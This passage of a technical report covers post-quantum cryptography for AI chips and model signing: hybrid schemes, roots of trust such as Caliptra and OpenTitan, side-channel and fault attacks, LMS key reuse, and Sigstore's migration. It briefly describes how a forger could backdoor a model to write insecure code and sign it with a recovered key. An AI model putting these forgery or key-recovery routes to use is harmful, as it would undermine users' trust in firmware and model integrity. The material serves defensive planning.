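An unstructured scheme, FrodoKEM, already exists. Its middle version has a public key and a ciphertext of about 16 kilobytes each, compared with just over 1 kilobyte each for ML-KEM-768. A less drastic change is to keep some structure but avoid power-of-two cyclotomic rings. NPR reports that a fairly simple change would protect closely related lattice methods from the attack. NTRU Prime, an older design, uses a different ring because its designers worried about this kind of algebraic shortcut.

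### Separate attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG's statement also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They come from a different AI result. OpenAI said on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a puzzle in which a solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm that counts the solutions to such puzzles, and a proof-checking program accepted the proof the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to lead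 an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Anthropic announced a refutation too, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. By November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) was already treating the hypothesis as false.

CIRG does not explain how the lattice attacks use this result. The obvious method would be to encode the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem and run the new algorithm on it. Structured lattices would suit this method because their regularity allows faster arithmetic, which would make the 3-SAT problem smaller.

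CIRG calls the attacks "slightly subexponential". Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, show how small such an improvement can be. Their algorithm extends an older method that combines noisy equations so that some of the unknowns cancel, and it doesn't use the OpenAI result. When the errors in learning with errors are small, it takes 2^(O(n/ln ln n)) steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n only because of the double logarithm, which is about 1.8 when n is 512 and 2.6 when n is a million. At real key sizes, the hidden constant matters far more than the double logarithm.

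These attacks therefore give no reason to think that anyone can break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. But they are relevant to hybrids, because an elliptic curve could still protect data if a classical attack on lattices became practical.

### Whether to use hybrids

A hybrid stays secure as long as either of its algorithms does, which is valuable when one of them is new. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested web connections that combined SIKE with X25519. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, but anyone who had recorded the test traffic would still have had to break X25519 to read it. A second algorithm can also protect against programming mistakes. In 2023 researchers found that the running time of some ML-KEM software varied slightly with the secret key, which let an attacker recover the key by measuring that time.

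Opponents of hybrids mainly object to the complexity. Developers have to maintain and test two algorithms, agree on how to combine them, and make sure an attacker can't get a system to accept only the weaker one. They may also have to migrate twice, first to the hybrid and later to post-quantum algorithms alone. Size is a much weaker objection, because X25519 makes an ML-KEM-768 exchange less than 3% larger, and adding a P-384 signature to an ML-DSA-87 signature increases the size by about 2%.

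The elliptic-curve half of a hybrid also stops helping once a CRQC exists. That may not matter much for model weights. If someone broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer in 2030 and a CRQC arrived in 2033, a hybrid would have kept recorded weights secret for three more years, by which time most would have lost their value. Users' conversations need protection for much longer, so a hybrid would help them less.

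Governments have weighed these arguments differently:

- The US NSA said in guidance updated in 2024 that it trusted ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone and did not require hybrids for national security systems. It allowed exceptions where a protocol needed one.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepted hybrids for key establishment as a temporary step towards post-quantum algorithms alone. It saw less benefit in hybrid signatures.
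- Germany's BSI recommended combining lattice methods with an established classical algorithm, for both keys and signatures.
- France's ANSSI expected hybrids in the products it certifies until about 2030, after which it might accept lattice methods alone.

Germany and France made an exception for hash-based signatures, which they considered mature enough to use alone. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the NCSC left its migration guidance unchanged after Anthropic's papers.

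The German and French positions are more convincing for key establishment, because the overhead is small and nobody can re-encrypt traffic that an attacker has already recorded. For signatures, the British view is reasonable where the owner can replace keys quickly, but the owner can't do that with a key in a chip's fuses.

### Choosing the second algorithm

All four governments were mainly discussing hybrids that pair a lattice method with RSA or an elliptic curve. Such a pair would not help against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run it could almost certainly break the RSA or elliptic-curve half with Shor's algorithm. CIRG recommends combining schemes with "different mathematical foundations", and against this threat both schemes also have to resist quantum computers.

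The table compares the pairs, assuming that the only algorithms to fail are those named at the top of each column.

| Combination | Classical attack breaks lattices | CRQC breaks RSA and elliptic curves | CRQC breaks both lattices and elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice alone | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Lattice and elliptic curve | Holds until a CRQC exists | Holds | Fails |
| Lattice and error-correcting code, for keys | Holds | Holds | Holds |
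| Lattice and hash, for signatures | Holds | Holds | Holds |

HQC, NIST's planned backup for ML-KEM, would be a natural choice to pair with it for key exchange, but the HQC standard is unfinished. HQC is also less independent of ML-KEM than it looks, because both hide a secret in noisy equations, each with its own regular structure. Classic McEliece, a code-based method with less structure, dates from 1978 and has survived far more scrutiny, but its public key is at least 261 kilobytes, which is too large for the key-exchange message in TLS.

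That size would hardly matter to a developer sending a terabyte of weights. The developer could split the AES key into two random-looking parts that are useless separately, then wrap one with ML-KEM and the other with Classic McEliece. An attacker would have to break both methods to read the weights. Sending the wrapped parts over a hybrid TLS connection would add X25519 as a third layer until a CRQC existed.

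Hash functions offer no practical way to establish keys, so they can replace or support lattices only for signatures. The Block reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, saw Anthropic's papers as vindicating plans to use hash-based signatures alone. Hash-based signatures already suit firmware best, and adding ML-DSA to them would add code but little security. For attestation, pairing ML-DSA with the hash-based SLH-DSA would guard against a lattice break, but SLH-DSA would slow every report.

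## Quantum-resistant roots of trust in existing and new AI chips

An AI chip can rely on post-quantum signatures from startup only if the first code it runs can check them. In the H100, that code is in the boot ROM, which cannot be changed. Adding a post-quantum check to a new chip takes very little silicon, but chips already sold may never get one, and most of the possible repairs leave a gap that the chip's owner could exploit.

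### The fused hash and the code that reads it

Storing a hash of the maker's public key in a chip's fuses, instead of the key itself, saves space, especially with post-quantum keys. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* gives 2,592 bytes for an ML-DSA-87 public key and 133 bytes for a public key on the 521-bit elliptic curve, but a SHA-384 hash of either takes 48 bytes.

The fused hash would remain secure against a quantum computer. An attacker could substitute their own key only by finding one with the same hash, which is far beyond what Grover's algorithm makes feasible. The same 48 bytes could also hold the hash of an ML-DSA or LMS key.

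The weakness is in the next step, when the boot code checks an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. A forger who had recovered the maker's private key could put a valid signature on altered firmware and send it with the maker's real public key, which matches the fuses.

Adding a post-quantum check to later firmware does not fix a boot ROM that checks only conventional signatures. Espressif (2026), which makes ESP32 microcontrollers, describes a prototype bootloader that checks both an ML-DSA-65 signature and the usual elliptic-curve signature on the application. The trusted ML-DSA key is part of the bootloader's code. But the ROM checks only a conventional signature before starting the bootloader, so someone who can forge that signature could remove the ML-DSA check, sign the altered bootloader and install it. The extra check still helps against someone who can replace the application but not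 the bootloader.

The same may be true of the H100. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the security processor uses RSA to check the driver's firmware, but the documentation doesn't specify an algorithm for the boot ROM's earlier check on the security processor. If updatable firmware carries out the later check, NVIDIA could replace RSA in that check. But if the boot ROM's check uses RSA or elliptic curves, the ROM would still accept a forged version of that firmware. Software can change some of the security processor's settings without a firmware update. The documented examples include confidential computing mode and error correction, but not the signature algorithm.

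### Spare key slots and start-up patches

Some chips have room for several root keys. For example, *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for SLH-DSA keys in OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips. The factory fills the slots and locks them. After that, the chip's software can revoke a key, but nobody can write a new one.

On a chip whose ROM supports only elliptic curves, a spare slot could hold only another elliptic-curve key, which would delay an attack slightly. The fuses store only the key's hash, so a quantum attacker has no public key to attack until the first firmware release signed with the spare key. That release has to include the public key, and by the earlier estimates for P-384, breaking it would then take a little over an hour on a fast machine and about a month on a slow one. Three unused keys would therefore last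 about three months against the slow machine, and only on chips whose owners agreed to revoke the old keys.

Patching the start-up code would do more. Some chips read small patches from fuses before they run their ROM code, but a full ML-DSA check probably wouldn't fit. The ML-DSA-87 code from lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, takes up slightly more than 14 kilobytes, including signing and key generation. OpenTitan's eight root keys and their checksum take up 464 bytes of fuses. An LMS check would be much smaller on a chip that already has hashing hardware.

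The smallest useful patch would make the ROM hash the first stage of firmware instead of checking a signature, compare the result with 48 bytes in the fuses, and refuse to start firmware that didn't match. That stage could then check all later firmware with LMS or ML-DSA. Fixing the hash would prevent anyone from forging the first stage or replacing it, even to fix a bug. The maker would have to write the patch into each chip before a CRQC existed, with the owner's cooperation. The kernel documentation describes the H100's boot ROM as immutable and mentions no way to patch it.

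### An external security chip

Some boards have an external security chip, which NVIDIA calls an "eRoT" (external root of trust). It can check the contents of the flash memory before the GPU starts. The manufacturer could update or replace this chip for much less than the price of a GPU.

On the H100, this would protect only part of the start-up sequence. The driver supplies the next piece of firmware from the server's main memory, not the flash memory, so the external chip cannot check it.

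NVIDIA could combine two repairs. The external chip would use LMS to check the security processor's firmware in flash, and that firmware, once updated, would use LMS to check whatever the driver sent. A remote attacker who could forge RSA signatures would fail at both points. The owner could still remove the external chip or connect different flash memory, and the boot ROM would accept forged firmware. The combination therefore suits a company that wants to protect its own machines, but does little for a regulator who distrusts the owner unless the whole board is inside a sealed enclosure.

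### A new device key from the old secret

Attestation may be easier to repair than secure boot, because the verifier is outside the chip and can change its rules. The repair would go as follows:

1. The maker releases a firmware update that includes ML-DSA.
2. The chip puts a secret from its fuses through a one-way function to get a 32-byte seed, and generates an ML-DSA key pair from it.
3. The chip signs the new public key with its old elliptic-curve key.
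4. The maker checks that signature and issues a certificate for the new key under a post-quantum root.
5. Verifiers stop accepting the old certificates before anyone has a CRQC.

The maker has to finish the fourth step before a CRQC exists, because anyone with one could forge the signature used in the third. The UEFI Forum, which sets the standard for start-up firmware in PCs and servers, warns that deployed firmware is slow to change and hard to fix at scale. Missing the deadline would, however, be some evidence that a chip was smuggled, because a smuggler is unlikely to enrol stolen chips. A regulator could treat every chip without a new certificate as unverified.

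The repair works only if the chip has a random secret that is separate from its fused elliptic-curve key and has never produced a public key directly. If an H100 derived its ML-DSA seed from the elliptic-curve key alone, an attacker with a CRQC could recover that key, repeat the derivation and get the new key too. NVIDIA has published too little about the H100's fuses to show whether it has a separate secret. Storing a fresh random seed in flash memory doesn't avoid the problem, because the chip would need a secret the attacker couldn't recover to encrypt the seed.

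If the ROM accepts forged firmware that can read the fused secret, that firmware could also calculate the same seed and sign false reports. A design called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) prevents this. The ROM hashes the first stage of firmware, mixes the hash with the fused secret to produce a new secret, and blocks access to the fused secret before that stage runs. Changing even one bit of that firmware produces a different secret and therefore a different key, for which the maker has issued no certificate.

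An old chip with this design could keep producing trustworthy reports after its secure boot had failed. It would start forged firmware, but that firmware could not produce the endorsed key. The maker would have to leave the first stage unchanged, since any update would require another enrolment. Gu and colleagues found that altered firmware changes the H100's attestation key, so NVIDIA already has part of this design. The repair depends on whether the ROM or replaceable firmware does the mixing.

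Of these repairs, only a patch makes an old ROM reject a forged signature. The NSA's advice of 2 December 2026 allows for this limitation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency wants plans for equipment already in use to include "hardware replacements when necessary".

### How long accelerators stay in service

Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long a chip remains useful for frontier development. Cloud companies expect to keep their servers longer. Alphabet and Microsoft depreciate theirs over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon lengthened its estimate from five years to six in 2024, then went back to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI was advancing quickly. These are accounting estimates, and they cover ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

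Retirement dates are better evidence. NVIDIA launched the V100 in 2017, and Microsoft rented it out on its Azure cloud until September 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used.

Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre short of power may retire old ones sooner. Even so, an H100 bought in 2024 could easily still be running in 2030, and one that lasted as long as Google's oldest chips would run until 2032. That is near the early end of many forecasts for a CRQC.

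### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their processors, is the most relevant new design for AI chips. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that publishes it, lists Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners.

Caliptra has supported LMS since its first version. According to CHIPS Alliance, a fuse setting in that version controlled whether the ROM checked firmware with elliptic curves alone or also with LMS, and the fused hash covered 32 LMS keys. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, says manufacturers have put Caliptra 1.0 into commercial data-centre chips. Some chips now in use may therefore resist firmware forged with a quantum computer, if their makers turned on the LMS check.

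Version 2.0 added ML-DSA-87, and version 2.1, released in October 2025, added ML-KEM-1024. The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes how version 2.1 checks firmware:

1. The firmware arrives with a list of hashes of the maker's elliptic-curve keys and another for its post-quantum keys. The ROM hashes both lists together and compares the result with a single 48-byte value in the fuses.
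2. It checks that the keys in use are on the lists and that the maker has not revoked them. Each key has its own revocation fuse.
3. It checks two signatures, one on the P-384 curve and one that is either LMS or ML-DSA-87. Two fuse bits select which.
4. The signed header contains the hash of a table, which in turn contains the hash of each piece of firmware. The ROM checks these hashes before running anything.

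The scheme is a hybrid, so an attacker has to forge both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA or LMS signature. The chip's owner can require a second pair of signatures made with the owner's own keys. The maker can list up to four elliptic-curve keys and either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, but has to choose them all before selling the chip because one fused hash covers them. An LMS signature includes a path of 15 hashes through a tree, so each key can sign 32,768 times. All 32 keys together can sign about a million times, which is probably more than any chip maker needs for firmware releases.

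OpenTitan's designers chose a different hash-based method, SLH-DSA. The first production chips check an SLH-DSA signature at start-up alongside an elliptic-curve one. An SLH-DSA public key is only 32 bytes, so the chip can store the key itself instead of its hash. However, according to *CNSA 2.0* (2026), a guide to the NSA's requirements, the agency prefers LMS for firmware and also permits ML-DSA-87, but excludes SLH-DSA from national security systems. OpenTitan's second generation adds ML-DSA-87.

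### Area, time and memory

Caliptra does its lattice calculations in a dedicated hardware engine called Adams Bridge. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives the engine's area as 0.1096 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process, including memory and protection against physical attack. That is about 0.013% of the area of an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, but it would be a much larger share of a small security chip. The *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation* puts the engine's area at about 3.4 times that of Caliptra's P-384 circuit.

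OpenTitan's developers had to save more space, since some of its chips do nothing but security. They are extending an existing coprocessor for RSA and elliptic curves instead of adding a separate engine, but the old hardware is a poor fit for the new algorithms. According to *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan*, both standards specify a particular way of multiplying, which is hard to speed up with circuits built for another.

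lowRISC expects the additions to double the coprocessor's area, by about 604,000 gate equivalents (a gate equivalent is the area of one simple logic gate). About 80% of that is memory. Signing creates most of the demand, and lowRISC reduced its data memory from 164 kilobytes to under 32 by recalculating large tables whenever the chip needs them.

| Design | Post-quantum check | Size of the hardware | Working memory | Time to verify | Signature |
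|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 2.x | ML-DSA-87 | 0.1096 mm² (also does ML-KEM-1024) | about 60 kilobytes | about 31 microseconds at 600 MHz | 4,627 bytes |
| Caliptra 2.x | LMS | Hash circuit the chip already has | Not published separately | Not published separately | 1,620 bytes |
| OpenTitan, second generation | ML-DSA-87 | about 604,000 extra gate equivalents | 48 kilobytes, including code | about 3 milliseconds at 100 MHz | 4,627 bytes |
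| Espressif prototype | ML-DSA-65 | None, software only | 72 kilobytes | Not published | 3,309 bytes |

(The first row's verification time is for an earlier version of the engine, from May 2025. OpenTitan's figures are from simulation, because two of the four hardware extensions were still in development when lowRISC published them.)

A verification time of 3 milliseconds is short enough for secure boot, which a server's PCI Express cards have to finish within 120 milliseconds of power-on. OpenTitan aims for 100 milliseconds, and verifying its two stages of firmware would take about 6 milliseconds in total.

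Signing is harder to fit within the start-up time limit. OpenTitan's protected version takes about 1.2 million clock cycles per attempt and averages 3.85 attempts per signature, which comes to 46 milliseconds at 100 MHz. But about one signature in a hundred takes at least 16 attempts, or 190 milliseconds, which is well past the limit. lowRISC therefore plans to sign outside the normal start-up sequence. Adams Bridge needs only about a quarter of a millisecond for an average signature.

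Area and speed are therefore not good reasons to leave post-quantum checks out of an AI accelerator. Designing, testing and certifying these checks takes far longer than their hardware requirements would suggest. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of up to four years for new security hardware is more relevant than any figure in the table.

### Leaks and faults in the new engines

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes, so someone who measures it over many signatures can sometimes work out the private key. This endangers attestation, where the chip signs with a private key, especially when the chip's owner is the adversary and can take as many measurements as they like. Secure boot is not exposed to this leak because checking a signature involves no secret.

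The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret into random parts so that measuring one part reveals nothing about the secret. Masking is harder for ML-DSA than for RSA or elliptic curves, which each have one main operation to protect. ML-DSA uses several kinds of calculation that need different kinds of masking, and the chip has to convert between them.

Masking also takes more hardware or time. In Adams Bridge, it multiplied the area by six and made signing 37% slower, according to the *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation*. For OpenTitan, lowRISC first tried masking in software, which increased the time for an ML-DSA-65 signature from 4.5 million clock cycles to 107 million. A small circuit that handles the conversions should bring the slowdown below 30%.

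Karabulut and Azarderakhsh recovered secret keys from an October 2024 version of the Adams Bridge engine by measuring about 10,000 signatures on a test board. Saarinen's *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (2025) examined the May 2025 version, whose designers had masked only some of the steps. His simulations showed that the engine still leaked information about the key while loading and transforming it, though he did not recover a key. He thought the engine's speed might protect it in practice, because it moves so many bits at once that a measurement reveals little about any one of them. Version 2.0, released in October 2025, includes what CHIPS Alliance describes as side-channel countermeasures.

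An attacker can also try to disturb the chip with a brief voltage change as it decides whether a signature is valid, and this does affect secure boot. Saarinen found that the engine relied on the firmware to reject certain malformed signatures, a dependency the hardware documentation did not mention. The firmware already had a fix, but he argued that an attacker might be able to make the chip skip that check. He had not tested this on a real chip.

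These attacks require possession of the chip, while an attacker with a CRQC needs only its public key. A leaky ML-DSA engine is therefore still an improvement if the chip also keeps its elliptic-curve signature and the verifier requires both signatures. The larger worry is that Adams Bridge is fixed hardware, which Saarinen points out nobody can patch, so a chip maker that had finalised its design in the summer of 2025 would have kept the older engine permanently. OpenTitan therefore does most of its masking in software and leaves some memory free for later improvements.

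### DICE, SPDM and the TPM

A chip with a post-quantum engine also needs standards for how it identifies itself. Caliptra's version of DICE starts from a random 512-bit seed in the fuses and derives both an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-DSA-87 key pair at each layer. Recovering the elliptic-curve key would not reveal the seed, so this design avoids the possible flaw in repairing the H100. CHIPS Alliance calls it "Quantum Resilient DICE".

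SPDM 1.4 allows ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures, but devices take time to adopt a new version. Converge Digest reports that BlueField-4, NVIDIA's new network processor for AI data centres, attests through SPDM 1.1, which has no post-quantum signatures. The latest TPM specification also defines ML-DSA signing keys, but a TPM reports on the server's software and cannot make up for a weak signature from the GPU.

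### What the manufacturers have announced

AMD has made the clearest announcement of a post-quantum root of trust. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reports that the new central processors have a root of trust with 4,096-bit RSA and post-quantum algorithms, and that the first servers with them would arrive in the last quarter of 2026. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* also reports the post-quantum cryptography. The same processors run AMD's Helios racks of 72 AI accelerators, but the processors' root of trust does not protect the accelerators' own firmware.

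NVIDIA helps develop Caliptra and offers cuPQC, a library that runs post-quantum algorithms on GPUs for customers' applications, but neither shows how its GPUs check their own firmware. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. This does not show that the system is quantum-resistant, because AES encryption can still depend on keys agreed with elliptic curves.

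| Maker | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | RSA firmware checks on Hopper and Blackwell, with some newer signature lengths that match P-384; P-384 attestation on the H100; partner in Caliptra | A post-quantum root of trust in any GPU, sold or announced |
| AMD | Post-quantum algorithms in the root of trust of Venice central processors | Which algorithms, whether they cover attestation, and whether AMD's accelerators have them |
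| Intel | Post-quantum resilience as a goal "in the coming years", stated in August 2025 | Dates, algorithms and products |
| Google | Partner in Caliptra | Whether its own AI chips use Caliptra or another post-quantum root of trust |
| Huawei and other Chinese makers | Nothing specific to the root of trust | Whether they plan one, and whether it would use Chinese or US algorithms |

Buyers would have to ask each chip maker which signatures the boot ROM requires, whether the fuses turn on the post-quantum check, and which secret the device keys come from, because a list of partners can't settle these questions.

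### A chip designed in 2027

Suppose a maker freezes an accelerator's design in 2027, starts selling it at the beginning of 2029, and expects the first chips to run until the end of 2034. The designers have to use algorithms that NIST has already finished standardizing, which probably rules out FN-DSA and HQC.

If the ROM accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, the damage depends on when a CRQC appears. The table uses Project Eleven's three dates, each taken as the end of the year, and assumes that sales continue for two years and that each chip lasts six years.

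| CRQC at the end of | First chips, in service to 2034 | Last chips, in service to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Exposed for 4 years | Exposed for 6 years |
| 2033 | Exposed for 1 year | Exposed for 3 years |
| 2042 | Not exposed | Not exposed |

A clear warning in 2031 would come too late for these chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the maker would need one to four years to change its designs, so replacements would appear between 2032 and 2035. Owners would then have to buy and install them.

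Suppose the ROM requires both a P-384 signature and an LMS one, and the chip signs its attestation reports with both P-384 and ML-DSA. A CRQC in 2033 would let an attacker forge only the P-384 signatures, so the chip would still reject altered firmware. If somebody broke ML-DSA in 2032, attestation would be at risk, but the maker could switch it to SLH-DSA with an LMS-signed update. Each chip would derive a new key from its fused seed, and the maker would certify that key while the P-384 signature still proved the chip's identity.

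The firmware check is the part that most needs to be right in 2027, because if it is sound, the maker can replace the chip's other algorithms by update, provided it has left enough memory for them. The maker is less locked into its choice of ML-DSA engine if the chip can also run a different algorithm in software. Even a slow one would help, since an attestation report that takes a second to sign is still usable.

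## Signing model weights and software with quantum-resistant keys

A company that signs models or software can change signature algorithms without new chips, because ordinary programs do the signing and most of the checking. But it has to wait until its users' programs can check the new signatures. In late 2026 the main tools for signing AI models still relied on elliptic curves.

### From weight files to a checked signature

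A large model usually consists of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. A publisher can use it with Sigstore, a free open-source signing system, as follows:

1. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. It can hash large files in pieces.
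2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It creates a temporary elliptic-curve key pair. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to that account.
4. The program signs the manifest with the temporary private key.
5. It records the signature in Sigstore's public log and gets back a proof that the entry is there. The manifest, signature, certificate and proof go into a separate file, so the model files don't change.
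6. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, certificate and proof, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The user has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because an impostor can get a valid signature under their own account. Nearly all the computing time goes into hashing. At a gigabyte per second, a processor core would take about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte of weights, whichever signature algorithm the publisher chose.

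Publishers can also sign with a long-lived key. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and users check the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe or that its publisher trained it honestly. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) claims only that nobody has tampered with the model after training. If someone poisoned the training data or swapped the weights before signing, the signature would still be valid. Maruseac and colleagues want to add details such as the training data and hardware to the format, but signing such a claim shows only who made it. The log helps against a dishonest employee who signs a bad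 model in the company's name, because the company can find the entry.

### What a forger with a CRQC could do

An attacker who wanted to pass off altered weights as NVIDIA's could start with the public certificate. It contains NVIDIA's public key, presumably elliptic-curve or RSA, from which a CRQC could recover the private key. The attacker could then train the model to write insecure code in certain situations, hash the changed files and sign a new manifest. Anyone who downloaded the model from a compromised mirror and checked it would see "Verification succeeded". An attacker with the maker's firmware key could sign malicious firmware in the same way.

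NVIDIA's instructions have users download the certificate from the same service as the model. This gives attackers an easier target than NVIDIA's private key, because an attacker who could impersonate the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together without that key. Users can prevent this by checking signatures against a copy of the certificate they saved earlier.

A forger could also target Sigstore's temporary keys, the login provider's key or the certificate service's key, according to the developer Hayden-IO in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*. A forger who broke any of these would still have to put the false signature in the public log, where the real publisher could notice it.

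Breaking the log's own key would be worse. The log stores its entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the hash at the top. This signed hash is called a checkpoint. An attacker who forged one could show a victim a version of the log that includes the false signature, while everyone else sees a version without it. Independent witnesses normally sign checkpoints to prevent this, but Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* points out that a CRQC could forge their elliptic-curve signatures too.

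### When an old signature is still good evidence

After a CRQC exists, an elliptic-curve signature from 2026 will look the same as a forgery backdated to 2026. Verifiers can use the log to tell them apart because its hash tree would still be secure, and a forger can't add an entry later without changing the top hash. Anyone with a genuine checkpoint from 2026 can use a proof from the log to confirm that it already held the signature then. In a log with a billion entries, that proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

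Users can rely on a log checkpoint only if they can tell that it is genuine. Hayden-IO therefore proposed that Sigstore sign each checkpoint with both Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, and ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum one. If someone broke elliptic curves, users could keep trusting elliptic-curve signatures up to a certain position in the log and require post-quantum signatures after it. The ML-DSA-65 signature would add 3,309 bytes to each checkpoint and protect every entry under it. A timestamp from an outside authority can protect a single file in the same way, but only if the authority signs the timestamp with a post-quantum algorithm.

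Users would have to choose the right cut-off. If a government had been secretly forging signatures for two years before the cut-off, users would trust those forgeries. The forgeries would still be in the log, so publishers could search it for signatures they had not made.

An archive that already holds signed models can protect them before a CRQC exists:

1. Check each model's signature, certificate and log proof, and hash its files again to make sure they match the manifest.
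2. Put the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one bundle, and hash the bundle.
3. Join the bundle hashes in a hash tree and sign the root with SLH-DSA. For 1,000 models, even the 30-kilobyte version of the signature adds only 30 bytes per model, plus ten hashes to prove each one's place in the tree.
4. Record the new signature in a log with post-quantum checkpoints, and send copies of the root to other organisations.

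The archive's signature shows that the publisher's signature was valid when the archive checked it. A publisher that still exists can sign the old manifest again with a new key. If SHA-256 began to look weak, the archive would have to rehash the weights with a stronger function while it could still trust the old hashes.

### Sigstore's unfinished migration

Sigstore's developers originally allowed only one signature algorithm, ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, in most of the system. They had good reason to be cautious, because some software for checking web login tokens had let the token name its own algorithm and accepted "none", as Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes. Trail of Bits has since helped add a set of fixed algorithm combinations, from which the user chooses in advance, and has written trial versions of LMS and ML-DSA.

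Sigstore's public service is moving more slowly. Sigstore (2025) preferred ML-DSA to SLH-DSA for its smaller signatures, but decided to wait for well-tested code in Go, the programming language its services use. According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 Sigstore* (2026), the community had proposed a timeline but was still working on the design. Sigstore later dropped a plan to make a new version of its log the default, partly because it expects the post-quantum change to disrupt users' programs anyway.

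*Simplicity through Transparency*, a conference abstract by Sigstore maintainer Hayden Blauzvern of Google, describes a newer design that reduces the evidence a user needs to little more than a signed checkpoint. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool has no documented post-quantum option. Its instructions for key pairs use elliptic curves, and a key stored in a hardware module must be on one of three NIST curves.

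Transparency.dev reports that operators of some other logs already sign checkpoints with ML-DSA in Tessera, a program for building logs.

Kevin Conner of Red Hat built three prototypes to compare ways of changing Sigstore. The sizes below are from *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026).

| Design | Certificate | Log entry | Complete signature file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore now | 750 bytes | 1.7 kilobytes | 6.5 kilobytes |
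| Post-quantum signatures on the log only | 750 bytes | 6.4 kilobytes | 16.9 kilobytes |
| Post-quantum signature in every certificate | 7.9 kilobytes | 19.3 kilobytes | 43.6 kilobytes |
| One post-quantum signature for a batch of certificates | 550 bytes | 490 bytes per certificate, in a batch of 295 | 15.1 kilobytes |

The largest signature file is only about 0.00003% of the size of a 131-gigabyte Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue. The log keeps an entry for every signature, though, so a million entries would take up 19.3 gigabytes instead of 1.7. Batching avoids this growth, but every user's program would have to change and signers would have to wait for a batch to fill.

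All three prototypes still sign the model itself with an elliptic-curve key. This weakness is smaller than it appears, because the temporary key's certificate expires after about ten minutes and users can check that the log received the signature before then. Google's fast attack design would need about ten minutes to break the key, even with half the calculation done in advance.

### Keys for signing firmware

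Signature size matters more for firmware than for model weights, because the first program a chip runs may be very small. The table compares signature sizes with a terabyte of weights and a 64-kilobyte boot image.

| Signature | Bytes | Share of the weights, in parts per billion | Share of the boot image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 0.1 | 0.15% |
| LMS, 34 chains | 1,452 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
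| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 4.6 | 7.2% |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 7.9 | 12% |
| SLH-DSA, small version at the highest security level | 29,792 | 30 | 47% |

LMS takes the least space of the post-quantum options, but reusing one of its one-time keys can be disastrous. For example, a server might sign a release with key 500 on Monday and then fail. If staff restore Sunday's backup, the server's count goes back to 499, and it signs the next release with key 500 again.

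An attacker can combine the two signatures to sign any message if each digit of its hash is at least as large as the smaller of the two digits already signed in that position. In the version with 67 chains, each digit of a random message's hash has about a 70% chance of meeting this condition, and all 64 digits have about 1 chance in 10 billion. A graphics card that tried a billion variations of a malicious firmware image per second would find a match in about ten seconds. The three check digits can make the search thousands of times longer, but it would usually still take only hours, without a quantum computer.

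NIST requires these signing keys to be kept in a hardware module. Staff have no backup of the key or of the count of used one-time keys, so they can't restore an old count and cause the module to reuse a one-time key. The module should record each one-time key as used before it releases the signature. If the power fails between those steps, the module loses only one of its thousands of one-time keys.

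The drawback is that if a module breaks, its private key is lost. A chip maker should therefore create separate LMS keys in several modules at different sites, and register all the public keys before selling the chip. Caliptra's 32 LMS keys are more than enough for this.

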